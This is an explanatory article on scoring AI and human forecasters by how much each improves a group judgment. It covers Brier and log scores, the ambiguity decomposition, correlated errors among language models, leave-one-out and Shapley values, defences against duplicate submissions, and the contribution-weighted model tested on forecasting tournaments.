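# Scoring an AI advisor by its marginal contribution to a group judgment

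## Standalone scores and the accuracy of a group

Forecasting panels, medical boards and investment committees combine their members' opinions into one judgment, and many such groups now consult AI systems. Evaluators can score such a system either by how accurate it is when it answers alone or by how much it improves the group's accuracy. The two scores can rank the same systems differently, since an accurate system may repeat what the group already knows, while a less accurate one may correct the group's mistakes.

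An organisation that wants to add an AI forecaster to an existing group forecast needs to know what each candidate gets right that its experts get wrong, as well as which candidate has the best record. The record is enough if the AI will replace the experts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives an example of such a choice. It lists the median forecasts of surveyed experts for six events alongside forecasts from three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

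An advisor here is any person, model or AI system whose judgment feeds into a group judgment. The aggregate is the group's final judgment, and the aggregation rule is the procedure that produces it from the members' judgments, such as a mean, a weighted mean, a vote or a debate. An advisor's standalone score is its accuracy when it answers alone. A contribution score measures how much the advisor's presence improves the aggregate. The two main ones are the leave-one-out score, which compares the full group with the same group minus one advisor, and the Shapley value, which averages an advisor's effect over every order in which the group could form. Unlike its standalone score, an advisor's contribution score on a given set of questions depends on the group it joins and the aggregation rule.

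Developers now use language models in teams, in ensembles and as advisors to people, but most leaderboards still score each model alone. The leaderboard in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), for example, ranks models on their answers to a fixed prompt. Solo rank is a poor guide to a model's contribution to a group, at least among language models. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relation between the two in 12 of the 15 settings tested.

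### Proper scoring rules

Both kinds of score require a way to compare a forecast with what happened. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The squared error is (p − y)². A forecast of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The average of these errors over many questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A lower score is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add the squared errors for both possible outcomes and make the total negative, so their scores are twice as large in magnitude and higher is better. Both versions rank forecasters in the same order.

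The squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes that an event has probability q and reports p, her expected error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. For example, if she believes 0.7, she expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.25 from reporting 0.9. Absolute error, the distance between p and the outcome y, is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, the same forecaster expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so she does better by overstating her confidence.

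The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper and penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

Some questions are easier than others, so two advisors' standalone scores are directly comparable only if both answered the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of weather, where a forecaster can get a better score simply by working in a place or season that is easier to forecast.

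### The error of a mean

The simplest aggregation rule for probabilities is the mean, and its squared error has an exact relation to the errors of the members. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived that relation for groups of neural networks, though it holds for any advisors who give numbers. Let the members' forecasts be p₁ to pₙ and let m be their mean. Each member's error splits into two steps, from the member to the mean and from the mean to the outcome:

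pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average over all the members. The middle part drops out, because the members' distances from their own mean add up to zero. After rearranging, what remains is

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity term, which is the average squared distance of the members' forecasts from their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby called the diversity term "ambiguity", and the equation is called the ambiguity decomposition.

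If two members forecast an event at 0.9 and 0.5 and it happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The mean forecast is 0.7, and each member is 0.2 away from it, so the diversity term is 0.2² = 0.04. The squared error of the mean is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, which matches (0.7 − 1)². If the event had not happened, the average error would have been 0.53 and the error of the mean 0.49, but the diversity term would still have been 0.04. The diversity term depends only on the forecasts, so a group can compute it before any question resolves.

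A squared distance is never negative, so the mean's error is never larger than the members' average error, but it can easily be larger than the best member's. In the example, the forecaster who said 0.9 had an error of 0.01, which is smaller than the mean's.

The decomposition also answers the organisation's question exactly, provided the organisation takes a plain mean of its existing forecast and one AI forecast. Suppose the group gave 0.8 and 0.4 to two events, both of which happened, for a mean squared error of 0.20. One candidate gives the same forecasts and so has the same error. A second candidate gives 0.4 and 0.7, for an error of 0.225. Adding the first leaves the group's error at 0.20, while adding the second moves the aggregate to 0.6 and 0.55 and cuts the error to about 0.18, even though the second candidate is less accurate on its own. In general, the better addition is the candidate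 with the lower value of its own error minus half its mean squared distance from the group's forecast. A candidate less accurate than the group still improves it if the candidate's error exceeds the group's by less than half that distance.

None of this carries over unchanged to other rules for combining or scoring forecasts. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended the decomposition to a broad family of losses (penalties for error) and found that each loss needs its own way of combining forecasts. For the log score it is a normalised geometric mean, which combines 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.75 instead of 0.7. With that rule, the group again gains the same amount over its average member whether or not the event happens, about 0.11 in log-score units. With the ordinary mean, the group still gains, but by 0.04 if the event happens and 0.29 if it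 does not.

Votes are harder to deal with. Wood and colleagues proved that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, no way of combining them has a diversity term that is independent of the truth. For example, when three voters split two to one, the majority vote beats the average voter if the two are right and does worse if they are wrong, even though the amount of disagreement is the same in both cases.

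### Diversity at a given level of accuracy

A forecaster who is far from the others is often far from the truth as well, and then raises both terms of the decomposition, the average error and the diversity. Disagreement alone is therefore not a good reason to add an advisor. The table adds a third forecast to the pair of 0.9 and 0.5, again for an event that happens.

| Forecasts | Average member error | Diversity term | Error of the mean |
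|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.250 |

With the forecast of 0.1, the diversity term more than doubles, but the group's error nearly triples. The forecast of 0.8 lowers both diversity and the group's error. More diversity reduces the group's error only when the members' average error rises by less than the diversity does.

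Experiments with neural networks support this. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small networks with ensembles of larger ones at reading handwritten digits. The small networks were much more diverse, but the larger ones were so much more accurate individually that their ensemble had lower error. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to create diversity by withholding a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each of five networks. Each network also learned less as a result, so their combined error was about the same as with nothing withheld, and in other set-ups it could be higher or lower.

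Forecasting tournaments show on a larger scale how weak members can lower a group's accuracy. Metaculus runs a series in which AI forecasting bots compete with professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means that the two sides did equally well. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus had also found in the spring round that results worsened once a team grew past about ten bots. The teams used the median of their members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so the decomposition does not apply to them exactly. The drop is more striking because a median resists outliers better than a mean does.

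Both terms describe the group as a whole, and neither measures the contribution of any one member. Adding an advisor changes the average error, the mean and every other member's distance from the mean, so finding its contribution means comparing groups that include it with groups that do not.

### Error correlation

How much a group gains from averaging depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Error correlation is the degree to which two advisors err in the same direction on the same questions. For two advisors with errors e₁ and e₂, the squared error of their mean is

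¼(e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂)

The first two parts reflect each advisor's own accuracy, and the last reflects the error they share. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) uses the same product of errors to explain why some models add more to an ensemble than others. If two advisors estimate a quantity, such as next week's deaths in an epidemic, one may be too high and the other too low. The product is then negative, and the errors partly cancel. Errors in probabilities for a single yes-or-no event cannot cancel this way, because the outcome counts as 1 or 0 and no forecast can be above 1 or below 0. For these events, the group gains from combining advisors who make their large errors on different questions.

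Correlated errors also limit how much adding advisors can reduce a group's error. Suppose n advisors all have the same mean squared error s, and the product of any two advisors' errors averages r times s. The mean squared error of their average forecast is s(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r). If r is zero, ten advisors cut the error to a tenth of s. If r is 0.6, ten advisors leave 64 percent of it, and adding more cannot bring it below 60 percent. Some of that remaining 60 percent comes from chance, which affects every forecaster alike, and the rest comes from mistakes the advisors share.

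Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because accurate models that give the same correct answer can all be marked wrong. Still, an organisation that fills its group from the top of a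 leaderboard risks choosing models that make the same mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 AI models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and the paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these correlated errors. Unequal skill probably contributed too, since a majority vote gives the weakest model the same weight as the best.

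Unequal weights are one remedy. Krogh and Vedelsby showed that, at the best weights for a weighted mean, a member's mean squared error minus its mean squared distance from the aggregate is the same for every member with nonzero weight. The remaining members get zero weight because they are too inaccurate or too closely correlated with the rest of the group.

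## Leave-one-out and Shapley scores, worked through for three advisors

Suppose three advisors estimate a new quantity every week and the group takes the mean of their estimates. Advisor A has a mean squared error of 4. Advisor B is a copy of A and always gives the same estimate as A. Advisor C has a mean squared error of 6, but its errors are independent of A's. All three are unbiased, so each advisor's errors average out to zero over time. With no advisors, the group uses a crude guess with a mean squared error of 10.

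By standalone score, A and B tie for first place and C comes last. The contribution scores depend on the error of every coalition, meaning any subset of the advisors treated as its own group. The mean of A and B equals A's estimate, so its error is 4. The errors of A and C are independent, so their product averages zero and the mean of the two estimates has an error of (4 + 6)/4 = 2.5. In the full group, A's estimate counts twice. If a and c are the errors of A and C, the error of the mean is (2a + c)/3, and its average square is (4 × 4 + 6)/9 = 2.44.

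The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the amount by which it brings the error below 10.

| Coalition | Error of the mean | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 4 | 6 |
| C alone | 6 | 4 |
| A and B | 4 | 6 |
| A and C, or B and C | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| A, B and C | 2.44 | 7.56 |

### The leave-one-out score

If N is the full group, advisor i's leave-one-out score is

v(N) − v(N without i)

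A's leave-one-out score is 7.56 − 7.5 = 0.06, and B's is the same. C's is 7.56 − 6 = 1.56. C is the least accurate advisor but has by far the highest score, because neither A nor B can replace it.

The leave-one-out score measures how much the group's error would rise if one advisor were dropped from the current group. Dropping A barely raises the error, since B still supplies the same numbers. But the scores are valid for only one removal at a time. Dropping both A and B raises the error from 2.44 to 6, an increase of 3.56, although their two scores add up to only 0.11. An organiser who wants to shrink a group this way should remove one advisor and recompute the scores before considering another removal.

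### The Shapley value

The leave-one-out score measures each advisor's contribution as if it were the last to join, while the Shapley value averages the advisor's contribution over every order in which the advisors could join. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) notes that Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 and that it became a central idea in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how they might divide it. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

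Three advisors can join in six orders. In each order, an advisor gets credit for the value it adds on arrival.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 1.56 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 1.56 |
| B, C, A | 0.06 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C, A, B | 3.5 | 0.06 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0.06 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Average | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.35 |

The same calculation as a formula, for n advisors, is

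φᵢ = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of advisors in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A it is 1/3 when nobody has arrived, 1/6 when only B has, 1/6 when only C has and 1/3 when both have. A's Shapley value is therefore 6/3 + 0/6 + 3.5/6 + 0.06/3 = 2.60. The last term is A's leave-one-out score divided by n, as Feng and colleagues point out. It accounts for 0.02 of A's 2.60, while the corresponding term accounts for 0.52 of C's 2.35.

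C ranks well ahead of the copies by leave-one-out score but behind them by Shapley value. The main reason is the Shapley value's first term, which measures what an advisor adds to an empty group and so depends only on its standalone accuracy. This term is 2.00 for A and 1.33 for C.

A Shapley value is a way to divide credit among advisors, but a poor guide to which one to drop. If the organiser had room for only two advisors and dropped C, which has the lowest Shapley value, the error would rise to 4. Dropping either copy instead would leave it at 2.5.

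### The four axioms

Averaging over orders of arrival may look like an arbitrary way to divide credit. The argument for it is that four conditions together rule out every other way. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, use them as a standard of fairness for paying people who sell training data:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full group. The three Shapley values add up to 7.56.
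- Symmetry: two advisors who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score, as A and B do.
- Null player: an advisor who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. B is not such an advisor. It adds nothing to A alone, but it adds 6 when it arrives first.
- Additivity: if the value of a coalition is the sum of its values on two sets of questions, each advisor's score is the sum of its scores on the two sets.

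To see why these axioms allow only one set of scores, take a game that is worth one unit if every advisor in a chosen set is present and nothing otherwise. Advisors outside the set are null players and get zero. Those inside are interchangeable, so they must share the unit equally. The first three axioms therefore fix every score in this game. Any other game is a sum of multiples of such games, so additivity fixes its scores too.

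For the three advisors, the multiples are 6 for A, 6 for B, 4 for C, −6 for the pair A and B, −2.5 for each pair that includes C, and 2.56 for all three. A's Shapley value is its own multiple plus half the multiple for each of its pairs and a third of the multiple for all three, or 6 − 3 − 1.25 + 0.85 = 2.60. The −6 is the overlap between A and its copy, B, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

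Leave-one-out scores satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Here they add up to 1.67, far short of the 7.56 that efficiency requires. That is a serious defect if the organiser has a fixed prize to divide among the advisors, but it matters much less if the only decision is whether to keep a particular advisor.

The Banzhaf value, a common measure of voting power, also lacks efficiency. It is the plain average of what an advisor adds to each possible coalition of the others. A's is (6 + 0 + 3.5 + 0.06)/4 = 2.39 and C's is (4 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.56)/4 = 2.14. Instead of efficiency, it has the property that any two advisors' scores add up to the score they would get if they merged into one, which Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) call 2-efficiency in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*.

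All three scores are weighted averages of the same marginal contributions. The Shapley value gives each coalition size equal weight. The Banzhaf value gives each individual coalition equal weight, which favours middle sizes because there are more coalitions of those sizes. The leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the largest coalition, which contains all the other advisors. With ten advisors, the contribution to an empty group gets a tenth of the weight in the Shapley value and 1/512 in the Banzhaf value.

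### The value of an empty group

The error of 10 for a group with no advisors was an assumption. Leave-one-out scores do not depend on it, but Shapley values do. Raising it to 16 would add 2 to every advisor's Shapley value, which would keep the ranking the same but change the advisors' shares of the credit. C gets 31 percent of the credit when the figure is 10 and 23 percent when it is 4.

The right value for the empty group is not obvious, since a group with no members makes no forecast. Kim and colleagues, in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, leave the empty group out and reweight the other coalitions, which here would give A 0.90 and C 1.53 and so reverse their order. Feng and colleagues set the empty group's value to a floor, such as zero or the score from guessing. An organisation that adds AI systems to an existing forecast has an easier choice, because that forecast remains when no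 AI takes part and its error can be measured.

Very small coalitions raise the same difficulty. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows this for scores that value training data. A handful of data points may be too few to train a model, so the analyst has to decide what such a coalition is worth. The software package opendataval ignores coalitions of fewer than five data points by default.

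A forecasting group could similarly refuse to publish a forecast that rests on a single advisor and use the crude guess instead. Each advisor alone would then have a value of zero, and the Shapley values would become 2.27 each for A and B and 3.02 for C. C would now score higher than the copies, although the full group's forecasts and its error of 2.44 would be unchanged. Diehl and Wilson warn that whoever runs the scoring could search for a rule that favours particular contributors. Publishing the rule before the outcomes are known would make that harder.

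### What a copy does to the scores

If B leaves, A's leave-one-out score rises from 0.06 to 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. A and C can then join in only two orders. A adds 6 if it joins first and 3.5 if it joins after C, so its Shapley value is 4.75. C adds 4 if it joins first and 1.5 if it joins after A, so its Shapley value is 2.75. Both scores now rank A above C.

The next table shows the effect of the reverse change, adding copies of A to the pair of A and C. Its last three columns give the combined score of A and all its copies.

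| Estimates in the mean | Group's error | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 2.50 | 3.50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| A, one copy, C | 2.44 | 0.11 | 5.20 | 4.78 |
| A, two copies, C | 2.63 | −0.54 | 5.27 | 3.54 |

If one developer owns both A and the copy, copying raises the developer's total Shapley value but reduces its total leave-one-out score almost to zero. If a rival owns the copy, A's developer loses under both methods, since A's Shapley value falls from 4.75 to 2.60 and its leave-one-out score falls almost to zero. C's Shapley value also falls, from 2.75 to 2.35, though its forecasts have not changed.

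The first copy makes the group slightly more accurate because it raises the weight on A's estimate from 50 percent to about 67 percent, which is closer to the best weight of 60 percent. The second copy raises the weight to 75 percent, and the group's error goes up, but the combined Shapley value still rises.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sellers of identical data, who each get half of the Shapley credit. If one seller enters a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds and the other's falls to one third. Agarwal and colleagues reject leave-one-out scores because they would give both sellers zero even before any copying, however useful the data.

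Han and colleagues proved more general results for games in which contributions shrink as coalitions grow and a copy adds nothing once the original is present. In these games, the copier's total Shapley value rises or stays level with each copy and approaches the value of the original working alone, which would be 6 for A. The total Banzhaf value stays the same after one copy and then falls towards zero. The total leave-one-out score is zero once there is a copy. The three-advisor example departs slightly from these assumptions, because copying an advisor gives its estimate more weight in a plain mean.

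### Remedies from data markets

Most work on copying is about markets that pay owners of training data according to how much it improves a model. Copying data is very easy, and so is submitting one forecast under two names.

Some remedies give less weight to small coalitions, where a copy can still earn credit as if it were new. The Banzhaf value does this, and so does a "Robust Shapley value" that Han and colleagues designed for the purpose. With one copy present, it gives A and B 1.60 each and C 1.69. A developer who owned both A and B would get 3.20 in total, compared with 4.75 for entering A alone. However, the scores no longer add up to the group's full value.

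Agarwal and colleagues instead multiply each Shapley value by a penalty that grows with the seller's similarity to the others. At the setting they recommend, one exact copy halves the score. If A and B count as identical and C as entirely different, A and B get 1.30 each and C keeps 2.35. This removes the gain from copying, but it also hurts the advisor who is copied. If a rival copied A, A's score would fall from 4.75 to 1.30. The penalty can also lower the scores of two honest forecasters whose forecasts are similar because both are close to the truth.

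Another approach treats copies as one participant. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, group near-identical submissions into clusters, compute Shapley values for the clusters and divide each cluster's score among its members. Here the cluster of A and B would get 4.75 and C would get 2.75, as if the copy had never entered. In a simulated market with eight data providers, a provider who submitted duplicates under several names received 1.74 times its honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times under the clustered version.

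The division within a cluster can again reward extra names. If A shares a cluster equally with an honest forecaster who happens to agree with it, A can raise its share from a half to two thirds by entering a second name. Clusters also depend on the similarity threshold the organiser sets. Burnat and Davidson tested a provider that divided its data among three names without duplicating anything. This multiplied its ordinary Shapley payment by 1.60, and the similarity test could not detect it. With a loose threshold the multiple rose to 1.84, because the method merged unrelated providers. Only evidence about who owns which account would help against this kind of splitting. A developer could try the same thing in a forecasting group by entering the parts of one system as separate advisors.

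If the organiser knows who copied whom, it can restrict the order in which advisors join. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) places original data before anything derived from it. With A and C first and B last, A gets 4.75, C gets 2.75 and B gets 0.06, the small amount it adds to A and C. Derived data that brings new information still earns credit under this rule.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* leaves the Shapley formula alone and changes the measure of a coalition's value.

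In that 2019 paper's experiment with handwritten digits, a party that entered four copies of its data raised its combined Shapley value when accuracy was the measure. Under the new measure, its combined value stayed equal to the honest party's.

Every remedy gives up some desirable property. Agarwal and colleagues proved that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both distribute the full value and remove the gain from copying. Burnat and Davidson proved that when exact Shapley values are computed over submitted names, there are always some cases where a participant gains by splitting in two.

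Groups of AI advisors can have this problem even if nobody cheats, since models from the same company tend to share errors. Clustering can also protect the aggregate. If the organiser averages within each cluster before averaging across clusters, extra copies cannot pull the aggregate towards A the way the second copy did in the table. Correcting the scores alone would not remove that distortion.

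### Cost and sampling

Leave-one-out scores for n advisors require n + 1 evaluations, one for the full group and one for each group with a member missing. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values require evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions. For three advisors, this is 4 evaluations versus 8; for ten, 11 versus 1,024; and for thirty, 31 versus more than a billion.

Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026), in *modelimportance*, timed both approaches on simulated forecasts, running four processes in parallel. With only five quantities to predict, going through all the subsets took more than 20 minutes once there were more than 12 models. The time for leave-one-out scores grew linearly up to 100 models. Each coalition needed only a new average of existing forecasts, whereas advisors that are language models and debate would need a new debate for every coalition.

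Sampling makes Shapley values practical to estimate for larger groups. The organiser draws a random order, adds the advisors one at a time, records how much each changes the group's score, and repeats with new orders. Each order yields a contribution for every advisor, as *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) explains, and an advisor's average contribution estimates its Shapley value. *Data Shapley* (2019) introduced a shortcut that ends a pass once the coalition's score is close enough to the full group's and records zero for every advisor still to join.

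A formula in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a sufficient number of orders. To bring one estimate within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

r² log(2/δ) / 2ε²

orders, where r is the range of the advisor's marginal contributions. A's contributions range from 0 to 6, so an estimate within 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes about 6,600 orders. That is absurd for three advisors, who have only six possible orders. But the number does not grow with the size of the group unless the range does. With thirty advisors, it would mean about 13,000 evaluations to score one of them, instead of a billion.

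Precision matters here because the scores of A and C differ by only 0.25. Scores can also vary because the underlying models give different results between runs. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) describes the Banzhaf value as more robust to this variation than Shapley values estimated with the shortcut.

Feng and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores correlate with Shapley values in their pools of language models, so they use leave-one-out scores instead and avoid most of the computation. This is riskier when a pool contains near-identical advisors, because those advisors' leave-one-out scores can fall almost to zero while their Shapley values stay high.

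## Weighting human forecasters by what they add to the crowd

Human forecasters often duplicate one another because they read the same news and share many assumptions. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, used leave-one-out scores to find the people who improve a crowd's forecasts. They call their method the contribution-weighted model. It has five steps:

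1. For each resolved event, take the mean of all the judges' forecasts and score it from 0 to 100. For a yes-or-no event the score is 100 − 100(m − y)², where m is the mean forecast and y is the outcome. A crowd that always says 50 percent scores 75.
2. Remove one judge, recompute the mean and score it again. The drop in the score is that judge's contribution on that event.
3. Average the judge's contributions over all the events the judge answered, and do the same for every other judge.
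4. Drop every judge whose average is zero or below.
5. Forecast new events with a weighted mean of the remaining judges' forecasts, with weights proportional to their average contributions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, gives an example. Nine judges give an event a probability of 0.2, a tenth says 0.7, and the event happens. The tenth judge moves the mean from 0.2 to 0.25, which raises the crowd's score from 36 to 43.75, a contribution of 7.75 points.

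### Volunteers and professional economists

The first study used Forecasting ACE, a website where volunteers gave probabilities for events in politics, business, military affairs and other fields. Between July 2010 and January 2012, 1,233 judges made forecasts on 104 yes-or-no events. The judges chose which events to answer, and the average judge answered about ten. Budescu and Chen gave weights only to the 420 judges who had answered at least ten. For each event, they computed the weights from the other 103 events.

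| Aggregation rule | Judges | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 88.26 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 220 | 86.46 |
| Equal weights, judges with ten or more events | 420 | 83.73 |
| Equal weights, everyone | 1,233 | 83.62 |
| Standalone weights, best 220 judges | 220 | 80.07 |
| Standalone weights | 420 | 77.35 |

Contribution weights closed 28 percent of the gap between the plain mean of the 420 judges and a perfect score of 100, cutting squared error from 0.163 to 0.117. When Budescu and Chen repeated the analysis with a logarithmic score, the weights closed only 7 percent of the gap.

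The abstract's total of almost 200 events includes 90 from a second test, which ran from January to April 2012. This test was closer to real use because the weights for each event came only from events that had already resolved. The model scored 87.90 against 83.56 for the plain mean and did better on 71 of the 90 events. The paper reports a 39 percent improvement, but these mean scores imply 26 percent. On the 16 economic events, the model did worse than the plain mean, scoring 78.59 against 83.73.

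The second study used the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for different ranges of inflation and GDP growth. The data cover the 52 quarters from the start of 1999 to the end of 2011, though the paper's introduction gives the number as 53. Budescu and Chen updated the weights once a year, using only earlier years. For inflation, the model scored 60.97 and the plain mean 57.86, so the model closed 7 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Giving every range the same probability would have scored 57.15. For GDP growth, both the plain mean (53.39) and the model (54.48) fell below that level, and their difference was not statistically significant.

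Of the 76 inflation forecasters who had made at least ten forecasts, 15 had standalone scores below 57.15 but positive average contributions, meaning that they improved the crowd's forecast on average. An organiser who kept only forecasters with standalone scores above 57.15 would have lost these 15. Another two forecasters had standalone scores above 57.15 but negative average contributions.

### The Good Judgment Project

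In *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (2016), Chen, Budescu and colleagues tested the method on a larger geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, the winning team. Its volunteers worked alone or in teams. Some received training in probabilistic reasoning, and in the second year some teams had professional coaches. The analysis included judges who had answered at least 20 questions. The scores below come from a presentation of the results, *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*. The last two columns show how much of the remaining gap to 100 the contribution weights closed.

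| Group | Plain mean | Standalone weights | Contribution weights | Gap closed from plain mean | Gap closed from standalone weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, alone, untrained | 87.98 | 90.69 | 94.08 | 51% | 36% |
| 2012–13, alone, trained | 90.61 | 92.84 | 96.64 | 64% | 53% |
| 2012–13, team, untrained | 90.77 | 93.40 | 95.20 | 48% | 27% |
| 2012–13, team, trained | 93.12 | 95.20 | 97.23 | 60% | 42% |
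| 2013–14, alone, untrained | 89.82 | 91.83 | 93.67 | 38% | 23% |
| 2013–14, alone, trained | 90.67 | 92.38 | 93.33 | 29% | 12% |
| 2013–14, team, no coach | 95.30 | 95.67 | 95.77 | 10% | 2% |
| 2013–14, team, coach | 95.13 | 95.09 | 95.67 | 11% | 12% |

Contribution weights did best in all eight groups, but their advantage shrank in the second year. The advantage was about half a point for the second-year teams, whose plain means were already above 95.

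Standalone weights had done much worse than the plain mean on Forecasting ACE, but here they beat it in seven of the eight groups. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) also found that weighting people by past performance beat an unweighted crowd. The earlier failure may have come from the particular weights, which Budescu and Chen describe only as depending on each judge's past score. Weights proportional to scores of, say, 70 and 90 would have left the aggregate close to the plain mean, not six points below it.

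### Being right when the crowd is wrong

Budescu and Chen attribute the model's advantage to the similarity of most judges' forecasts. Judges who make similar forecasts get similar standalone scores whether they are right or wrong, so those scores barely separate them. Contribution depends on how a judge differs from the crowd. Suppose one judge repeats the crowd's forecast of 0.95 for an event that happens. For a different event, which also happens, the crowd says 0.2 and another judge says 0.6. The first judge has a standalone score of 99.75 and the second has 84, but only the second improved the crowd's forecast.

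A little algebra shows how far this explanation goes. Let c be the mean forecast of the other judges, p the judge's own forecast and n the number of judges including this one. The judge's contribution on one event is

(100/n) × [2(y − c)(p − c) − (p − c)²/n]

The judge's standalone score minus the score of the other judges' mean is

100 × [2(y − c)(p − c) − (p − c)²]

Both formulas start with the crowd's error multiplied by the judge's departure from the crowd, so both reward a judge for being right when the crowd is wrong. An organiser could therefore get much the same benefit from standalone scores by subtracting the crowd's score on the same events. The standalone weights on Forecasting ACE apparently lacked this correction, and judges could raise their scores by choosing easy events. Some of the advantage of contribution weights in that study may come from adjusting for difficulty.

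Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, adjusted for difficulty by measuring each person's accuracy relative to others on the same questions, using data from the Good Judgment Project. They then took the first 30 forecasts on each new question and kept the 10 or 20 from people with the best record in the previous season. This improved the crowd's forecasts, most clearly when they combined individual forecasts using the mean. They did not test contribution scores, so the study does not show whether those scores select forecasters better than relative accuracy does.

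The two formulas differ in their second term, which penalises distance from the crowd. In the contribution formula, this penalty is very small when the crowd is large. Suppose the other 99 judges average 0.7 on events that happen 85 percent of the time. A judge who always says 1 is overconfident and has the same mean squared error as the crowd, 0.15. Yet this judge's contribution is about twice that of a perfectly calibrated judge who always says 0.85, because the crowd's mean is too cautious and a forecast of 1 raises it more.

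The mean of a diverse crowd's probabilities tends to be too cautious, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). The model may therefore gain partly by selecting bold judges. An organiser might get some of that gain by moving the plain mean away from 50 percent, but Budescu and Chen did not include this in their comparisons. Boldness would be a bigger concern if the organiser also paid judges by contribution, because they could then profit from exaggerating.

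A fairer comparison of the two scores needs forecasters who all answer the same questions. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, came close to this with the US and European surveys of professional forecasters. They excluded people with long absences and estimated the remaining missing forecasts. They tested each selection method on 30 combinations of region, economic variable, period and forecast horizon, selecting people by their results in the previous quarter.

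| Selection method | Mean squared error relative to the whole crowd |
|---|---|
| Small group with the best standalone scores | 0.84 |
| All positive contributors, equal weights | 0.89 |
| All positive contributors, contribution weights | 0.96 |
| Best positive contributors, equal weights | 0.78 |
| One removal at a time, recomputing after each | 0.74 |

Selecting forecasters by contribution score still produced a better group than selecting them by standalone score, but only after Olsson and Loveday also dropped the weaker positive contributors. The difference between 0.78 and 0.84 is small compared with the variation in both ratios, which was about 0.3 between combinations.

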